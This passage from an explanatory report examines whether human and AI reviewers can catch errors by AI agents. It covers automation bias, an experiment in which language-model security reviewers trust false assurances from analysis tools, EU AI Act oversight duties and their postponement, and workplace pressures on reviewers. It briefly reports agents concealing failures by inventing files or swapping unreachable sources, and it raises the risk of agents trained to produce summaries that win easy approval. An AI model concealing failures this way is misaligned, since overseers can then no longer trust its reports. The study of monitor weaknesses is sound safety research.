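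The paper argues for a list of proposals but doesn't test them. It mainly argues that Bainbridge's problem of fading skills also applies to agents, so better explanations and logs are necessary but can't be enough. Explanations rely on people's attention and judgement, which long use of agents may wear down, and a clearer display doesn't reduce the fatigue of a long session.

Some of the evidence for this claim comes from developers' own reports, but a randomised trial with 52 developers gives firmer support for one part of it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that developers who had AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used the AI for explanations instead of delegating the work to it. If they chose how to use it, the more curious ones may have both asked for explanations and learned more. Still, the result suggests that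 asking an agent how some code works may better prepare a developer to find a fault in it later, even if the explanation reveals none at the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about how developers train agents. Companies often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired reviewer may approve any fluent, confident summary, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose summaries are easier to approve and less useful for finding mistakes. The paper does not measure this risk, but it cites evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by inventing files or replacing a source they could not reach.

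### AI systems as reviewers

If people can't read everything an agent produces, another AI system could check it first. That system doesn't get tired, but it may rely too readily on what other tools report. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that looked for security flaws in code.

The researchers used pairs of functions from real software, one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw fixed. A separate program analysed each function and wrote notes, for example on whether the code checked that a number was within range before using it. The model then read the function and the notes and labelled the function "vulnerable" or "safe".

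Some of the notes were false. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that a repaired function still lacked one. The model could have detected either error by reading the function. For instance, one assurance cited a line as the safety check, but the line did something else. The table shows the results for one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

| Function and false note | Right verdicts with true notes | Right verdicts with false notes |
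|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss flaws, but false alarms made it more accurate. According to Liu and Gao, an alarm directed the model to a particular operation, where it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look. Across the study, models disputed false alarms in their written answers far more often than they disputed false assurances.

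To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

For deepseek-chat, this is 0.11 − (−0.12), or 0.23. Liu and Gao then registered a prediction that the average would be positive across seven models they had not yet tried. The average was 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models.

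Some models seemed to resist false assurances, but mainly because they called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The same DeepSeek model did this when it reasoned before answering. Without any notes, reasoning raised the share of flaws it found from 45% to 78%, but it then cleared only 36% of the repaired functions. Its sensitivity (d′) was roughly 0.5 with and without reasoning, so reasoning had mostly made it more likely to call any function vulnerable.

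True notes hardly helped either. Showing a model all of them raised accuracy by about two points, which was not significant. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the number of correct pairs fell to five or six, because the model tended to call a function safe once it had completed the list.

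Liu and Gao also tried remedies modelled on those for people, including a commit-first version. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the original functions, but the improvement was not replicated on new ones. The warning to recruiters didn't significantly improve their choices either.

Making verification a separate step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code on its own. The researchers then showed it which notes had turned out to be false, and it gave its verdict. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not significant.

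The false notes were made up, and the models saw each function on its own, so errors from real analysis tools may have different effects in whole programs. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and most ran without extended reasoning. Leading models from other companies may defer less.

Agents' summaries consist largely of assurances that the tests pass, the data are complete and the figures match the source. If the pattern is general, an AI reviewer that reads the summary along with the work may miss problems that contradict these assurances. It would be safer for the reviewer to check each assurance separately against the files and logs before judging the work as a whole.

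Such a reviewer would still be poorly placed to challenge the choices in the farming analysis, because none of them was an error. If the reviewer ran on the same model as the agent, it would also probably favour the same options.

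## Legal duties and working conditions that allow a challenge

A person who finds an error in an AI's output also needs the power to act on it. The farming analysts could have overruled their agent with one sentence, but a benefits officer or a recruiter may have a long queue of cases, software that makes it awkward to disagree, and a manager who expects the system to be right.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to secure some of this power. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, education and public benefits (Annex III), and AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider" and the organisation that uses it is its "deployer".

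| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with clear instructions |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Overseers who can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
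| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The table summarises the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the European Commission's *Article 14* and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. These articles rightly treat both information and authority as necessary for a reviewer. But Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Both articles also place duties on organisations without giving the reviewer a personal right to refuse an impossible workload.

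The duty on automation bias may be the easiest to meet and the least useful. A provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning led to some extra checking but did not significantly improve people's choices.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two competent people must each verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule as disproportionate, so it may not apply to arrests like the one in Kentucky. Article 26 still bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a biometric match from recorded material.

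The word "separately" matters because, in the flight simulations, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring example with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would take charge because responsibility was too diffuse.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

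Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office could therefore run an older fraud-scoring system for more than three years from now without having to give its reviewers the authority that Article 26 describes.

The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support staff in developing that knowledge but, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it applies from the later dates.

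The person a decision affects has different rights from the employee who reviews it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who thinks an AI-based decision has seriously harmed them can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the postponement does not mention this article. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that its practical effect will be limited anyway, partly because data-protection law contains an equivalent right. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that older right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating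 company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation can help someone contest a decision, but it usually comes after the organisation has made it.

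### When human oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even if organisations follow them. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases, but the research he reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably. The promise of human review still makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it could not otherwise have defended.

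The Dutch benefits scandal fits this argument. The authorities could point to a civil servant who reviewed every high-scoring file, although that person had no information about why the score was high.

People seem to value being able to request human review. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students and other staff. Twenty-nine people answered the opening questionnaire. When participants later sorted possible transparency measures by importance, 84% called the ability to request human review of an automated decision essential. The next most popular measures, including an explanation of the main factors and a statement of the model's confidence, each got 68%.

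Participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how much transparency they would need to accept AI in each of five roles. The average rose from about 6.5 for a chatbot that informs the public to above 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment. This rise is modest compared with how much participants disagreed, since individual measures had standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do barely changed the ratings.

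The participants were volunteers at one hospital, and they reported what they wanted, not what they would do. Someone who demands a detailed explanation may still accept the output without reading the explanation. But the result makes Green's worry more plausible, because a policy that promises human review offers people what they most want even if the review doesn't work. When the participants assessed practical proposals, they were less favorable to a right to contact a human for the uses with the highest stakes, where they doubted it was feasible.

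Green's argument depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If an agency would otherwise drop the algorithm, the rule does harm by keeping it in use. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors is probably better than no reviewer, unless the agency uses the reviewer as a reason to skip other safeguards or the reviewer overturns too many correct results.

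When an automated system fails, the person closest to it, such as a reviewer, can take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts concentrated on the operators' and pilots' mistakes.

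A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but US crash investigators also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car drive itself.

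### Tying the duty to tested performance

One reply to Green is that the law could require proof that oversight works, not just a person assigned to oversee. Such a requirement could build on the work of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either the person or the AI would alone.

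A regulator could turn the middle standard into a test. Reviewers would work at their normal speed on real cases mixed with known errors, and the deployer would have to show that they caught enough errors without rejecting too many correct results. Article 14 may allow such a test, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and the delayed technical standards could define "effectively".

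Such tests would need many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the system's real ones. Reviewers could pass a test of arithmetic errors and still miss every case in which nationality had raised a score. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that regulators still lack good methods for testing whether oversight meets legal requirements.

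Green also wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval. So he and the supporters of testing may disagree less about the test than about what should happen if reviewers fail it. Green would not let the agency cite that oversight to justify using the algorithm. A weaker law might only require more training and another test.

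Gaube and colleagues also don't expect one reviewer to catch everything, so their framework has other people who watch the system's results over many cases and can retrain, restrict or suspend it. Someone in that position could have noticed the pattern in the Dutch fraud flags, especially if reviewers had a way to report their suspicions.

### Time per case

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims that a computer program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have opened the patients' files or read an explanation, however good.

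Even when each case takes little time to check, the total can also be more than a reviewer has time for. A recruiter who needs ten minutes to read an applicant's interview needs 50 hours for 300 applicants. If she has five hours, she can read 30 interviews, and will probably choose them from the top of the AI's ranking. She will then find some applicants whom the AI overrated, but none of those it wrongly placed near the bottom. Reading a few random interviews from further down would give her a chance to find some of them.

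### The authority to overrule

Employees who are formally allowed to overrule a system may still have good reason not to. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-based questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Researchers and journalists who examined the system cited lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Fear of supervisors is a poor reason to accept a result, although the low rate alone doesn't prove that staff accepted many wrong ones.

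Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. A target can even require staff to stay close to the algorithm's output. STAT News reported in 2023 that naviHealth, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves an employee almost no room to disagree. The company said the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage.

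Software can discourage disagreement even without such a target. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) analyses a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Applicants answer questions in a chat, the tool scores each answer, and recruiters receive a ranked list. They can open any application and see every answer with its score, which is more than many systems offer, but they can't edit a score. A recruiter who finds a mistake has to keep track of the correction elsewhere, while accepting the ranking takes no work.

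Recruiters were also not told that outside assessors, rather than a model, had produced some of the scores. This affects what a recruiter should check, because the models score one translated answer at a time and see nothing else about the applicant, whereas the assessors read the whole interview and could be influenced by signs of the applicant's background. The provider's own tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most commonly used models, but that result does not apply to the assessors. The tool had the information about who produced each score, so a simple label would have been enough to tell recruiters. The label would help a recruiter decide which scores to examine, though it would not explain them.

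The provider maintained that its tool only supports recruiters, who make the decisions. Brännström and colleagues object that the provider still bears some responsibility for decisions that rest on its scores. The problem grows if the municipality automates more of the process. It could use the tool only to screen applicants, to show scores next to the recruiters' own assessments of video interviews, or to replace those interviews. In the last case, recruiters would be responsible for choosing from a list they had no part in making. The manager formally responsible for the vacancy would know even less about how the list was made, because managers take part only at the beginning and end of the municipality's high-volume hiring.

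This analysis of how the process works did not measure how often recruiters accept wrong scores. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment. Three months later, the municipality reported adding formal checkpoints and new documentation to its hiring process.

### Reasons for overruling and for accepting

Organisations may ask employees to justify overruling a system but not accepting its output. A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows what this can do. Suppose a reviewer has checked a case and thinks the output is wrong with probability r. If she considers only the costs to herself, she will overrule it when

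r × A > (1 − r) × O + J

where A is the cost to her of accepting a wrong output, O is the cost of overruling a right one, and J is the cost of writing the justification. This is the same as

r > (O + J) / (A + O)

If either mistake would lose her an hour (A = O = 60 minutes) and she needs no justification, she overrules whenever she is more than 50% sure the output is wrong. If the justification takes half an hour (J = 30), she has to be more than 75% sure. The form makes her more reluctant to object but no better at recognising errors.

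Blame can have the same effect. If her manager criticises her for overruling a correct output but excuses her for following a wrong one, A might fall to 20 minutes. She then needs to be more than 75% sure that the output is wrong, even if there is no form to fill in.

Written reasons are still useful, because other people can check and learn from them. If the organisation required equally long reasons for accepting an output, J would appear on both sides of the first formula and cancel out. The reviewer would be back at 50%, but every case would take longer. People who accept most outputs might also start pasting in the AI's own explanation, much as most of the farming analysts repeated their agent's arguments.

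Having to give a reason does not always stop people from overruling a recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges overruled the default more often than not. Judges are used to giving reasons and have far more independence than a clerk in a job centre. They may also reject a sound recommendation out of habit, so frequent overruling is not necessarily good oversight.

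### Feedback on past decisions

Reviewers can only learn when to doubt a system if they find out how their decisions turned out. Students in the life-support simulation learned from one early failure, but at work the outcome may take months to appear, and a different department may see it. Gaube and colleagues say that feedback on past outcomes helps people interpret warning signs, and that a lack of it is one cause of fading skills.

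Some errors never produce feedback. A recruiter may learn that an applicant the AI recommended was a bad hire, but she won't learn that an applicant it ranked 200th would have been excellent unless the organisation also interviews some low-ranked applicants.

The AI Act will help a little, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be long enough to investigate a complaint, but it can take a year to see whether a new employee does well. By then, a deployer that kept the logs for only six months cannot compare the employee's performance with what the recruiter saw.
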